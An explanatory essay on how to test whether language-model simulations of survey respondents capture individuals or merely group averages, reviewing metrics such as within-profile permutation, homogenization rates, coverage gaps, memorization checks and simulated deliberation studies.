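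Ahn and colleagues' estimate for the mega-study also assumes that 61.2% of the variation was stable. Nobody can measure the actual share, because participants answered each question only once. The 61.2% comes from Twin-2K-500, which drew on the same pool of people but asked different questions. On that assumption, the full record recovers 9% of the question-specific signal. The same predictions would recover about 26% if only 30% of the variation were stable, and about 8% if 70% were. The figures for the variance explained, such as 4.44%, do not depend on this assumption.

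The larger problem is that a stable answer may not be a reflective one. A deviation counts as stable if it lasts about four weeks, even if Ruth is only repeating what she remembers saying last time. If someone spent those four weeks reading about assisted dying and changed her mind, the method would count the change as noise, just as it would a change of mood. The 61.2% is a limit on predicting people's first answers, and the limit for their reflective views could be higher or lower.

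## Tests that tell a group average from a model of the person

Even after subtracting the item mean, as Ahn and colleagues did, a model still gets credit for predicting Ruth's answers when its predictions rest only on how rural churchgoers answer. Several tests are designed to distinguish information about the group from information about the person. Some are in regular use, while others have mostly just been proposed. A small example shows what each one misses.

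### Eight people in two groups

Suppose eight people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. The four in group A answer 80, 70, 60 and 50, and the four in group B answer 50, 40, 30 and 20. The average is 65 in group A and 35 in group B. Here are three sets of predictions for them:

| Predictions | Mean error | Correlation across all eight | Correlation within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
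| Group averages (65 for A, 35 for B) | 10 | 0.80 | none |
| Caricature (90 for A, 10 for B) | 25 | 0.80 | none |
| Shifted answers (each person's own answer minus 20) | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The group averages and the caricature have the same correlation because both give one number to everyone in A and a lower number to everyone in B, and correlation ignores how far apart the two numbers are. A correlation of 0.80 would be far higher than the 0.197 that digital twins averaged in the mega-study. But neither set of predictions explains any variation within a group, since a person in A who answered 80 gets the same prediction as a person in A who answered 50.

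Only the shifted answers contain any information about individuals, and their mean error is twice that of the group averages.

### Beating the group average

The obvious test is to compare a model with a predictor that gives everyone their group's average. The caricature fails this test, with an error of 25 compared with 10 for the group average. A model that predicts better than an accurate group average must be using something besides membership of those groups.

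The shifted answers also fail this test, even though a researcher with a few real answers could remove all the error by adding 20 to every prediction. A model may therefore do worse than the group average only because it has the averages wrong.

*Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' predictions for demographic groups with a baseline cruder than a group average, which gave every group the same survey-wide figure. The baseline was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 set-ups. The models' median accuracy score was 0.832, but their median score for recovering the differences between groups was 0.060. Most of these models had not learned the group averages, so there is little point in testing whether they model individuals.

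A harder version of the comparison gives the model some of a person's answers and has it predict that person's answers on other subjects. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, did this with a 2024 telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan. Each prompt contained five background facts about a respondent, that person's answers to 28 questions, and the overall results for 14 other questions. The model then had to answer those 14 questions as that person.

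| Method | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Statistical model with background facts only | 47.0% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5) | 52.1% |
| Statistical model with background facts and the 28 answers | 58.3% |

Qwen beat the background-only predictor by five points, which suggests that it made some use of the person's other answers. It is hard to say how much, because Ku and colleagues didn't test the language models with background facts alone. The background-only predictor may also have been a weak baseline. It was given party identification, which should help a good deal with political questions, yet it beat guessing the most common answer by only 0.4 points.

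The test also required less transfer than the name suggests, since every target question was closely related to one of the 28. A model predicting trust in the executive branch, for example, was given the person's answers about trust in other institutions. The three language models did best, at 67% on average, on which party would do most for welfare, where knowing the person's party helps a lot. They did worst, at 23%, on where the person stood on an eleven-point scale between independence and unification with China. The statistical model that had learned from other respondents' answers got 56% right on that question.

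### Handing the predictions to the wrong people

Another test is to randomly reassign a model's predictions among the people and score them again. If the score drops, the original predictions reflected something about the people they were made for.

In the example, there are 70 ways to assign four predictions of 65 and four of 35 to eight people. Only two fit the answers this well: the original and the one that swaps the two people who answered 50. A match this good would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so the group averages pass at the usual 5% threshold, as does the caricature. Reassigning predictions among everyone can therefore show that a model has matched something about the people, but a model can pass by matching group membership alone.

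*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) tested whether a second model could match simulated answers to the right persona out of 75, and compared the results with 10,000 random relabellings. For personas based on two collections of chatbot conversations, the right persona had average ranks of 0.18 and 0.23, where 0 is best and guessing gives 0.5. The answers clearly reflected the personas. But stereotyped answers would also be easy to match if the personas came from groups as different as student nurses and retired soldiers.

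The remedy is to reassign predictions only among people with the same profile. Unlike unrestricted reassignment, this removes everything that demographics explain. Everyone in group A has a prediction of 65, so swapping these predictions changes nothing, and the test gives no credit to the group averages. It gives none to the caricature either. The shifted answers can be arranged in 576 ways within the two groups, and only the original arrangement fits perfectly. The researcher would swap Ruth's prediction with Joan's and see whether the fit got worse.

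This test still appears to be only a proposal for language models' opinion predictions. In the nearest published work, Wang and colleagues note that simulated answers could reproduce an experiment's average effect even if they were randomly reassigned to different people. They subtracted each experimental condition's average from people's answers and from the predictions of their simulated twins, then correlated the remainders. In an experiment that described the same choice in two ways, the twins' average effect was 0.94 standard deviations, fairly close to the real 0.76, but the correlation between the remainders was 0.003.

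In a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, the correlation that remained after removing each party's averages was 0.222 for GPT-5.4, the highest of six models, and 0.017 for a small Llama model. Part of that 0.222 may still reflect group averages, because people in the same party differ in age, education and ideology.

The main practical difficulty is that a researcher has to match people on every group attribute given to the model. If the prompt mentions Ruth's party but the researcher matches her only on age, sex, religion and schooling, the model can pass the test by predicting from how her party votes. With many attributes, few people share a complete profile, so the researcher might instead group people for whom a regression on the profile predicts similar answers. About 200 people would be enough to detect a within-profile correlation of 0.2 four times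 out of five.

Passing also proves little about how a model reaches its predictions. The interviewer who repeats Ruth's Friday answer would pass, and so would a model that relied only on the fact that Ruth gives low ratings to everything.

### Changing the label

Suppose a model predicts what Ruth would think on reflection, using a demographic description of her and her own account of her husband's last year. A researcher changes the description from a 74-year-old rural churchgoer to a young, secular graduate and leaves the account unchanged. If the prediction changes as much as it would without the account, the model is not using what she said.

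Changing the group label should still change the prediction somewhat, even when the model has evidence about the person. In the invented figures used earlier, people like Ruth had a 70% chance of saying no and the graduates had a 30% chance, a difference of 40 points. After the daughter explained Ruth's reason and the revised programme, the analyst's estimate for Ruth fell to 28%. If the same evidence counts equally for a graduate, it lowers 30% to about 7%. Changing the label should then move the prediction by 21 points. A model whose prediction still moved by 40 points would be stereotyping in the sense that Zhong and colleagues use, and one whose prediction didn't move at all would be ignoring relevant information.

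Nobody seems to have published this test with real people's statements. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) ran a similar test in *Plausible but Not Valid*, using their survey of Lithuanian employees. They changed one entry on a respondent's profile card, kept the rest, and had models answer the survey's 68 questions again.

| Entry changed | Movement in models' answers (standard deviations) | Real difference between the groups |
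|---|---|---|
| Managerial or other role | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | no clear difference |

Those movements are about the right size, which counts against the idea that models exaggerate every group difference. But a profile card gives a model little information about the person beyond the demographic label. The experiment tested how accurately models predict group differences, so it can't show whether they would stop relying on group averages for someone like Ruth.

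*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that, with ordinary prompts, replacing a person's entire demographic identity moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the new group's real views. This is almost the opposite of caricature, but such a model would pass a label test simply because labels barely affect its answers. So the researcher should also keep the label and change the person's statements, to check that the model responds to them.

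A label test also needs a placebo, which is an irrelevant change to the prompt. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) changed prompts about Turkish survey respondents. A change that ought to matter moved the average answer by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, while an irrelevant change moved it by 1.49. Some models apparently give different answers when almost anything in the prompt changes. Before attributing a shift in the prediction about Ruth to the word "churchgoer", a researcher should check how much the prediction shifts when the prompt includes an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of her front door.

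### Scoring people who disagree with their group

One person in group A and one in group B both answered 50. Predictions based on the group averages would place them 30 points apart, and predictions based on the caricature would place them 80 apart. If a model captures anything about individuals, its predictions for people like these should show it, but averaging the results over everyone can hide it.

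Choosing people whose answers differ from their group's usual one can bias the test. On a multiple-choice question, the usual answer is wrong for all of them by definition, so any model that sometimes gives another answer will look better than one that never does. Some of them also gave an unusual answer only because of their mood that day. It is fairer to choose people by their first answer, score the model on their answer when the same question is asked again later, and also report its results for typical group members. Park and colleagues' survey, which people took twice, allows something close to this.

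Other published tests are less suited to making this distinction. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tested whether models given the posts of 125 Facebook users could complete a personality questionnaire as those users. GPT-4's average error on openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, lower than the 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a general population. But the error was about 1.1 for the quarter of users with the lowest openness, compared with 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the top quarter.

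These users were unusually open as a group, with a median score of 4.25, so a model could do well on average by rating everyone as open. Two smaller models had an error of 0.47 without reading any posts. But the researchers grouped people by how their openness scores compared with the whole sample. Someone with low openness may be typical of people of the same age and schooling, so the result is better evidence that models struggle with extreme scores than that they struggle with people who differ from their demographic group.

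*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) includes personas that defy the usual expectations of their occupation. A language model invented these personas and the "true" facts about them, so they are limited to exceptions a model would generate. Ruth's reason for opposing assisted dying came from a particular spring and summer, and a model asked to invent an unusual churchgoer might never produce it.

### The homogenization rate

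In September 2026, Zhong and colleagues proposed a direct measure of how far models replace individuals with their group. They gave seven models profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, each listing six attributes, such as age and education. The models then answered 55 questions about values as each person.

For each group, such as people with a certain level of education, the researchers found the median real answer to every question. Call this list of medians c, the group's centre. With m for the model's answers for a person and h for the person's own answers, the measure is

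homogenization rate = share of people for whom ‖m − c‖ < ‖h − c‖

where the bars mean straight-line distance across all 55 questions. In words, it is the share of people whose simulated answers are closer to the centre of their group than their real answers are. If the answers of another random member of the group took the place of the model's, they would be closer about half the time, which gives a human baseline of 50%.

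| Model | Accuracy without and with profile | Homogenization with profile | Attributes passing the permutation test | Distance between groups (real = 1) | Homogenization with dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51, 0.49 | 28.0% | 1 of 6 | 0.52 | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34, 0.61 | 55.3% | 6 of 6 | 1.03 | 43.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.40, 0.61 | 66.9% | 6 of 6 | 1.77 | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60, 0.55 | 69.4% | 3 of 6 | 1.40 | 46.7% |
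| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55, 0.61 | 79.8% | 6 of 6 | 1.40 | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58, 0.61 | 80.8% | 6 of 6 | 0.95 | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56, 0.62 | 83.2% | 6 of 6 | 1.46 | 71.7% |

For the permutation test, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels among people 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. An attribute passes if the real rate is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. Five models passed on all six attributes, so their answers moved toward the person's own group and not just toward the middle of the scale. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between a person's answers and the model's across the 55 questions, averaged over people. They conclude that profiles improve accuracy by erasing what is distinctive about individuals.

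In the eight-person example, the measure gives a perfect model the same score as a caricature. The centre of group A is 65, so the group averages are closer to the centre than all four real answers. The same is true in group B, so the group averages score 100%. The caricature is 25 points from the centre in both groups, further than any real answer, so it scores 0%. A model that copied all eight answers perfectly would also score 0%.

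The real survey would produce a similar result. Hardly anyone answers near their group's median on all 55 questions, so an ideal predictor given only demographics would score close to 100%. Its guesses would also be the best available, because the conditional average has the lowest expected squared error. The models in this experiment had no evidence about the individuals to disregard. A model could therefore score 83.2% while doing its job well, and it would also pass the permutation test.

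Zhong and colleagues argue that gains in accuracy alone don't explain why models move towards the group. The profile lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.55, yet the model still homogenized 69.4% of people.

The case shows that a high rate isn't always a side effect of good prediction. It is weaker evidence that the model was stereotyping, because Qwen2.5 7B passed the permutation test on only three of the six attributes. A model can also predict poorly without stereotyping. Accuracy here is a correlation and homogenization is a distance, so a model's answers can get closer to a person's while correlating less with them.

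The ratio of predicted to actual distance between groups is better evidence, since a good demographic predictor would score about 1. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.1 have almost the same homogenization rate, but DeepSeek-V3 put the groups 1.4 times as far apart as they really are, while GPT-5.1 got the distance about right. On these figures, DeepSeek-V3's predictions exaggerated the differences between groups, and GPT-5.1 behaved much as a good demographic predictor would.

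Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a chat of up to five turns about careers or investments, in which the same background facts came up. Average homogenization fell from 66.2% to 43.8%. They suggest that a compact label triggers a group prototype and that conversation partly suppresses it.

But another model, GPT-5, wrote the user's side of these chats from the demographic profile, so they contained no real information about what the person thought. There was therefore no reason to expect answers that moved away from the group's centre to move towards the individual's. All five models that had gained accuracy from the profile did worse with the chats, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek were less accurate than with no information. When the researchers used 80 real conversations, the answers of three of four models again moved away from the group centres. That comparison also used the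 group centres rather than the people's own answers.

In a small further experiment with GPT-5.1, the researchers expanded the profile with statements based on the person's real survey answers, and homogenization rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suspect that the statements gave the model more clues about the person's group. But the answers may just as well have become more accurate, and we can't tell which happened from the homogenization rate.

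### Whether a simulated group includes anyone like Ruth

A silicon sample doesn't have to say which simulated person is Ruth, but it should include people like her. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, introduced a measure of this, the respondent coverage gap. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and find the distance from every real person to the nearest simulated one. To see how large that distance ought to be, they also find the distance from every real person to the nearest other real person. Then

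coverage gap = (95th percentile of distances to the nearest simulated person) / (95th percentile of distances to the nearest other real person)

The 95th percentile emphasizes people the simulation covers badly but keeps a few extreme cases from determining the result. A gap of 1 means the simulated group covers real people as well as a second human sample would.

The researchers used the American part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They compared real people who shared up to eight attributes with simulated people who had the same attributes. (In the election survey these could include party and ideology.)

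| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| A separate sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of how pairs of answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the group's real answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

Drawing each answer separately produces implausible people, such as a firm atheist who is sure of going to heaven, yet all six language models did worse. The comparison favors the two statistical methods, because they were fitted to the same people they had to cover. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the language models' totals on every question, the gaps shrank to between 1.13 and 1.23. These were smaller than the gap for separate draws but larger than the gap for the model of pairs, so wrong totals were only part of the problem.

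Llama 3.3 70B simulated people who were too typical, clustering near some real respondents and far from the rest. On the election survey, Qwen3.5 9B produced combinations of answers unlike any real person's. Simulating more people narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that ratio had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while separate draws reached 1.00. Larger models and longer answer histories narrowed the gap in most cases, but none did as well as the model of pairs.

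Older measures can miss this. One compares how strongly questions correlate across demographic groups. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among people with the same profile leaves that score unchanged, even though the shuffling could give one simulated person Ruth's view of assisted dying and Joan's view of God. Separate draws scored 0.994, compared with 0.995 for two halves of the human data scored against each other.

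The coverage gap is also limited, because it tests simulated populations and reveals little about the quality of predictions for a particular person. A perfect simulated sample would score 1 even if nobody could tell which member was meant to be Ruth. Predicting the group average for everyone would score very badly, even though that average is the best guess from a profile.

### Answers the model has already read

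All of these tests can mislead if the answers were in the model's training data. Özkan cites a count in which only one of 53 studies controlled for this.

Özkan's test with a past national election shows how recall can look like skill. When asked for the distribution of votes, a model came closer to the official result than the survey respondents' own reports of how they had voted. The result was well known before the model's training ended, so the model had probably just memorized it. Recalling the total did not help when the model answered as individual respondents. The largest party's share then came out at 88.0%, compared with 42.6% in reality.

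Researchers have three main ways to guard against memorized positions and survey results. They can write new questions, for which no survey results exist. They can study people who have published nothing. Or they can disguise names, for instance by giving a fictional name to the power plant that a group of citizens is debating. These measures work only if the questions are new and the model doesn't recognize what the disguised names refer to. Ku and colleagues describe their target questions as unseen, but they mean only that the prompt left out the person's answers to them. The survey dates from early 2024, so its published results could have been in the training data.

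A narrower check is whether a model can recite the questionnaire. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models reproduced at most 4.7% of the questionnaire items word for word, and that this was unrelated to how human the simulated answers looked. Memorized wording is therefore unlikely to explain their results, though the models could still have drawn on memorized findings.

These defences don't detect a memorized group average. A polling firm could write a new question about waiting periods for assisted dying, put it to Ruth, who has never published a word, and remove every name from the prompt. A model could still answer from training text about elderly churchgoers and euthanasia. Reassigning predictions among people with Ruth's profile would expose this, but it wouldn't expose a memorized position, because a model that has memorized Peter Singer's writing will distinguish him from other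 elderly Australian philosophers. A convincing study therefore needs to guard against both memorized averages and memorized positions.

Özkan ran one experiment that partly distinguishes a model of the person from a group average. The model received descriptions that included five of a Turkish respondent's values and predicted ten other attitudes. Adding the values to demographics alone improved the match with the real distribution of answers by about three points out of 100 in two models. Memorized national totals can't easily explain the gain, since they were equally available to the model with or without the values. But the score compares whole distributions of answers, so it doesn't show that the predictions matched the individual respondents.

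In an early example with a published author, researchers trained a version of GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's works in 2023, and experts often mistook its answers for his. The researchers checked for copied sentences, but a model that restated Dennett's known views in new words would pass that check. Disguising his name would not have helped either, because the model had been trained on his writings.

Questions far from anything in Dennett's books would have been a better control, but he died in 2024 and can no longer answer them. For an author, the group average is roughly the usual view of his school. Many philosophers share Dennett's view that the mind is a product of the physical brain, so a model that had learned only their shared views might have produced some answers that experts thought could be his. To test for that, the researchers could have had GPT-3 answer as several of those philosophers,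 then checked whether experts could tell which answers were meant to be Dennett's.

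## Whether reflection can be predicted from a profile

When the polling firm phones on Friday, Ruth can answer on the spot, and a model only has to predict her current opinion. She hasn't formed her Sunday answer yet, and it will depend partly on what happens over the weekend. Predicting it requires predicting both her initial opinion and how she will respond to the briefing, the doctors and the people at her table. Most tests of simulated respondents cover only the initial opinion.

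### Leike's proposal

Leike (2023) proposed recording people as they deliberate and training a language model on the recordings, which is one way to teach a model what a profile leaves out. The proposal appears in *사회적가치도입을위한제안*, the Korean translation of an English essay on importing society's values into AI.

Developers would collect questions on which reasonable people disagree even when they have the same information, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who asks about abortion. They would hire people from varied backgrounds to discuss these questions and explain what they decided, with an AI assistant to look up facts. Then they would fine-tune a model to imitate each participant, given that participant's background. To answer a new question, they would run many copies of the model with different backgrounds, let the copies deliberate, and combine the results by voting or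 looking for a compromise.

Leike proposes simulating the process because a reasonably representative citizens' panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and AI systems face millions of value questions. He offers the simulation as a cheap approximation and would leave important decisions to real people.

Leike doesn't think demographics describe a participant well enough, because people who share them often disagree. He would instead have each participant write a page or two about what shaped their opinions, including their upbringing, politics, firm moral convictions and formative experiences. Ruth's pages would probably cover her husband's last year. So Leike's optimism doesn't extend to predictions based only on age, sex, religion and schooling.

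He considers three ways to check the simulation. Developers could measure how well the model predicts the wording of recordings it hasn't seen, but he thinks this mostly rewards copying people's phrasing. They could ask participants to rate how well the model represents their values and the way they deliberate. Or they could compare a simulated panel's decision with a real panel's. He thinks this last check comes closest to measuring what matters but also costs the most.

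A simulation could pass that last check while misrepresenting most of its members, if the mistakes cancelled out. The participants' ratings do concern individuals, but Ruth might give a high rating to a simulation that argues her case better than she could. Leike says that developers can check the model properly only with the backgrounds of real people who could take part in a real deliberation. Yet he counts it as an advantage that the model could represent people who never took part, including members of groups that don't exist.

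Two weaknesses Leike lists are that models absorb stereotypes from their training text and that it is technically hard to make simulated people learn about a subject and change their minds as real people do. He calls the scheme a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but it represents people's current values, so developers have to record new deliberations when those values change.

### What could count as a reflective view

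To check a prediction about what someone would think on reflection, researchers need to know what that person actually thought after reflecting. They usually get this from a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A representative sample of the public attends an event like Ruth's weekend and answers a survey before and after it.

A person's answer after deliberating is still an imperfect record of what they would think on reflection. A few days is a short time to think about a hard question, and people may go along with a friendly group. Some would also have changed their answer without deliberating, so researchers need a control group that only takes the two surveys.

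It is cheaper to have people hear the arguments at home. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested a version of this with chatbots. They took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, with the average opinions before and after deliberation. They had 4,088 other Americans discuss the proposals with one of six chatbots, or discuss travel as a control. Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average.

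Across proposals, the average changes after these chatbot conversations tended to resemble those in the polls, whereas conversations about travel had no such effect. But the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls and hardly changed after the chatbot conversations. Two reasonable ways of informing people can therefore produce similar average changes but differ in how much they reduce partisan division.

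Researchers could also ask Ruth months later whether she still stands by her Sunday answer. This would catch views that came from one persuasive speaker and later faded. But Ruth might stand by an answer only because she remembers giving it, or abandon it because of a new bereavement rather than further thought. People can also sincerely endorse a view that someone manipulated them into holding.

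### A correct average with the wrong people

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used three large online deliberative polls to examine whether deliberation moves everyone's opinions in the same direction or changes their order relative to one another. Stanford researchers ran two of the polls with Meta, one about the metaverse and one about AI chatbots. Only these two had control groups, so the finding about order is based on them.

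Their measure was Kendall's τ (tau). Take every pair of participants and check whether the one who supported a proposal more before the event also supported it more afterwards. Then

τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs that swapped)

If everyone's support rises by two points, no pair changes order and τ is 1. If the second set of answers is unrelated to the first, about half the pairs change order and τ is about 0.

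| | Median τ | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, deliberated | 0.248 | 38% |
| 2022, took the surveys only | 0.296 | 35% |
| 2023, deliberated | 0.327 | 34% |
| 2023, took the surveys only | 0.385 | 31% |

τ was lower among people who had deliberated on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, so deliberation does reorder people. But its own contribution was only about three pairs in every hundred. Most of the swapping also happened among people who had simply answered the same questions twice, which means that much of it was noise or ordinary drift.

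Either way, a forecast of the average change can be right while the forecasts for individuals are badly wrong. In this invented example, four people with Ruth's profile rate their support for assisted dying from 0 to 100 before and after the weekend.

| Change in support | Ruth | Joan | Alan | Mary | Average change | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | +40 | 0 | −10 | +10 | +10 | |
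| Predict no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Predict the group's average change | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | 15 |
| Right changes, wrong people | 0 | +40 | +10 | −10 | +10 | 30 |
| Prediction from people's reasons | +30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +7.5 | 7.5 |

The model that assigns the right changes to the wrong people gets both the group's average and the spread of changes exactly right, but its error for individuals is twice that of predicting no change for anyone. The predictor who knows people's reasons gets the average slightly wrong but is far more accurate about individuals. A comparison of average shifts, such as Leike's preferred check or the one in *DeliberationBench*, would wrongly rank the first above the second.

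### Simulated citizens in South Korea

Simulated citizens can be used to forecast a public's considered opinion only if they start with realistic opinions and change them because of what they hear. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions on six models.

The study began with 640 invented Korean personas, each with an age, sex, education, region and short life story. The personas answered eight policy questions from two national surveys, choosing between two positions on each question. With the main model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the share among real respondents by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. For example, nearly every persona preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents.

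The researchers also checked whether the personas predicted the direction of group differences correctly, such as whether women favoured a position more than men. The personas matched the real direction in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. Many of the real differences were small enough to be sampling noise, but the personas did no better on the 39 differences larger than five points, matching 14 and reversing 19.

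The personas were also too alike. Three environmental questions in the original questionnaire asked people for their first and second choices from a list. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. This is partly because the researchers set the model to always give its most likely answer. But that setting doesn't explain the wrong averages, because the gap between simulated and real shares was no smaller when the researchers let the model's answers vary at random on the two-position questions.

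Adding a life story to the demographics didn't reduce the average gap per question, which was 41 points with no persona, 30 with demographics alone and 31 with both. This is only weak evidence against Leike's longer backgrounds, because an invented story can't contain a real person's reasons.

### Agents that need no one to persuade them

Jang and colleagues then put the personas in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each agent, a copy of the model playing one persona, spoke once in each of three rounds. The researchers asked each agent privately for its position before the discussion and after every round.

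In five of the six models, groups of agents reached nearly the same final positions whether or not the agents saw one another's contributions. In the original discussions, agents gave reasons and answered one another, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides, so the transcripts looked like good deliberation. To find out whether the discussion had caused these changes, the researchers repeated it as a "sealed monologue", in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. On whether to put the environment before economic growth, an average of 5.7 out of six GPT-6 Sol agents ended on the environmental side in both versions.

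Other agents did have some influence, mainly on whether to rely on penalties or voluntary efforts to solve environmental problems, the one question that had divided GPT-6 Sol's personas from the start. On average, 2.5 of the six agents favoured penalties after discussion, compared with just under two after a monologue.

A room's initial opinions also made little difference. On six of seven questions, rooms that began unanimous for either side or evenly split ended close together, on the side most personas had chosen in the survey. Jang and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, in which simulated partisans drifted during debates towards the model's own stance, whatever their persona. An agent playing Ruth could therefore adopt the model's opinion of assisted dying by the end of the weekend without being influenced by the doctors.

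When the researchers added one sentence reminding each GPT-6 Sol agent of its starting side before it first spoke, the share that changed sides fell from about half to 1% or less. The other models also became much less likely to change sides. How easily a simulated Ruth changes her mind may depend more on the wording of the prompt than on anything about Ruth. Someone reading the transcripts wouldn't notice the problem, because rooms in which nobody changed sides scored as well as the others on most measures of discussion quality, and sometimes better.

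### The Shin-Kori poll

The researchers next compared agents with a real deliberation. In 2017, a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Its members answered surveys at the start, after presentations and study materials, and finally after a three-day session.

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real people's answers to the first survey, choosing records that matched the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each prompt gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then went through three rounds of discussion or monologue.

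| Share for resuming construction, among those taking a side | Start | After information | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
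| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

Discussion moved the simulated panels by up to 18 points, while the real panel's share barely changed. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, although the real panel favoured resuming it. As in the earlier experiment, agents that heard no other speakers ended up fairly close to those that took part in a discussion, within nine points in every model.

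The agents were much better at ranking groups. When two groups in the real survey differed by more than five points, the models correctly identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. The agents' profiles included party affiliation, which the invented personas lacked, so the improvement may come more from a political attitude than from demographics.

Many panel members also changed individually, even though the overall figure held steady at 59%. The undecided share fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end, so at least about a third of the members went from having no answer to having one. They divided between the two sides in much the same proportion as everyone else. A prediction that nobody would change would therefore have been almost right about the overall figure but wrong about all of those people.

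In another test, the researchers showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only who had supposedly made the argument. When they labelled it as the agent's own previous contribution, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides. When they attributed it to another participant, 10% to 57% did, fewer in every model than when the argument had no label. A deliberative poll depends on people taking one another's arguments seriously, but these agents mostly followed the arguments they were told were their own.

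Information about how the real poll ended could also have affected the simulations. When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. To test this, the researchers renamed the reactors "Garam units 1 and 2", removed the date and disguised nearby places. No model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved further away. Information about the outcome therefore doesn't explain why the simulations failed. The disguise was incomplete, because the summaries still mentioned a 2016 earthquake in Gyeongju and the exact share of construction already finished. For the three models that got worse, the real names may even have helped.

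The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage in some ways. Real members spent three days with experts and moderators, while agents read two short summaries and wrote a few sentences per round. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, a handicap in a test of reflection. Each profile contained only five facts and none of the person's reasons. The poll's organisers released individual records only for the first survey, so nobody can check whether an agent's answers changed in the same way as those of the person it represented.

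### Following the same people through a discussion

America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters, does have individual answers from before and after. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave five models the participants' profiles, which listed 13 attributes including party, and had the models answer the survey questions with and without a balanced briefing. (Three of the models simulated only 100 of the participants.)

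Participants answered five questions about people on the other side, such as whether those people were thinking clearly. The real participants' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale. Among simulated participants, it rose by 0.50 points with GPT-5.1, fell five to seven times as much as in the real group with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, and barely changed with DeepSeek V3. The real participants had also talked to one another, while the simulated ones only read the briefing, so it is fairer to compare the direction of the change than its size.

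Wali and Tayyab also matched each voter GPT-5.1 simulated with the person it represented. When both had changed their answer, they moved in opposite directions 52.6% of the time on average, which is close to chance.

In a control condition, replacing the political briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta reduced simulated hostility by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Wali and Tayyab take this as evidence that political content triggers a stereotype of hostile partisans in GPT-5.1. The result is also a reason to distrust simulated changes of mind, since the drop was more than three times as large as the one deliberation produced in real partisans.

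Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, gave their models more information about each person. They recorded the private opinions of 2,788 Americans before and after discussions in groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." The researchers then built a digital twin of each participant from demographics, the person's first opinion, their written reason for it, and their first public post. They scored each twin by the difference between its change of opinion and the person's.

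The twins' opinions converged more than real people's did. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 on a six-point scale among real people, and by 0.34 among twins running on a small Llama model. One participant was still writing in the last round that mainstream news organisations were biased, but the participant's twin switched position and ended up agreeing as strongly as the scale allowed that these organisations do a good job.

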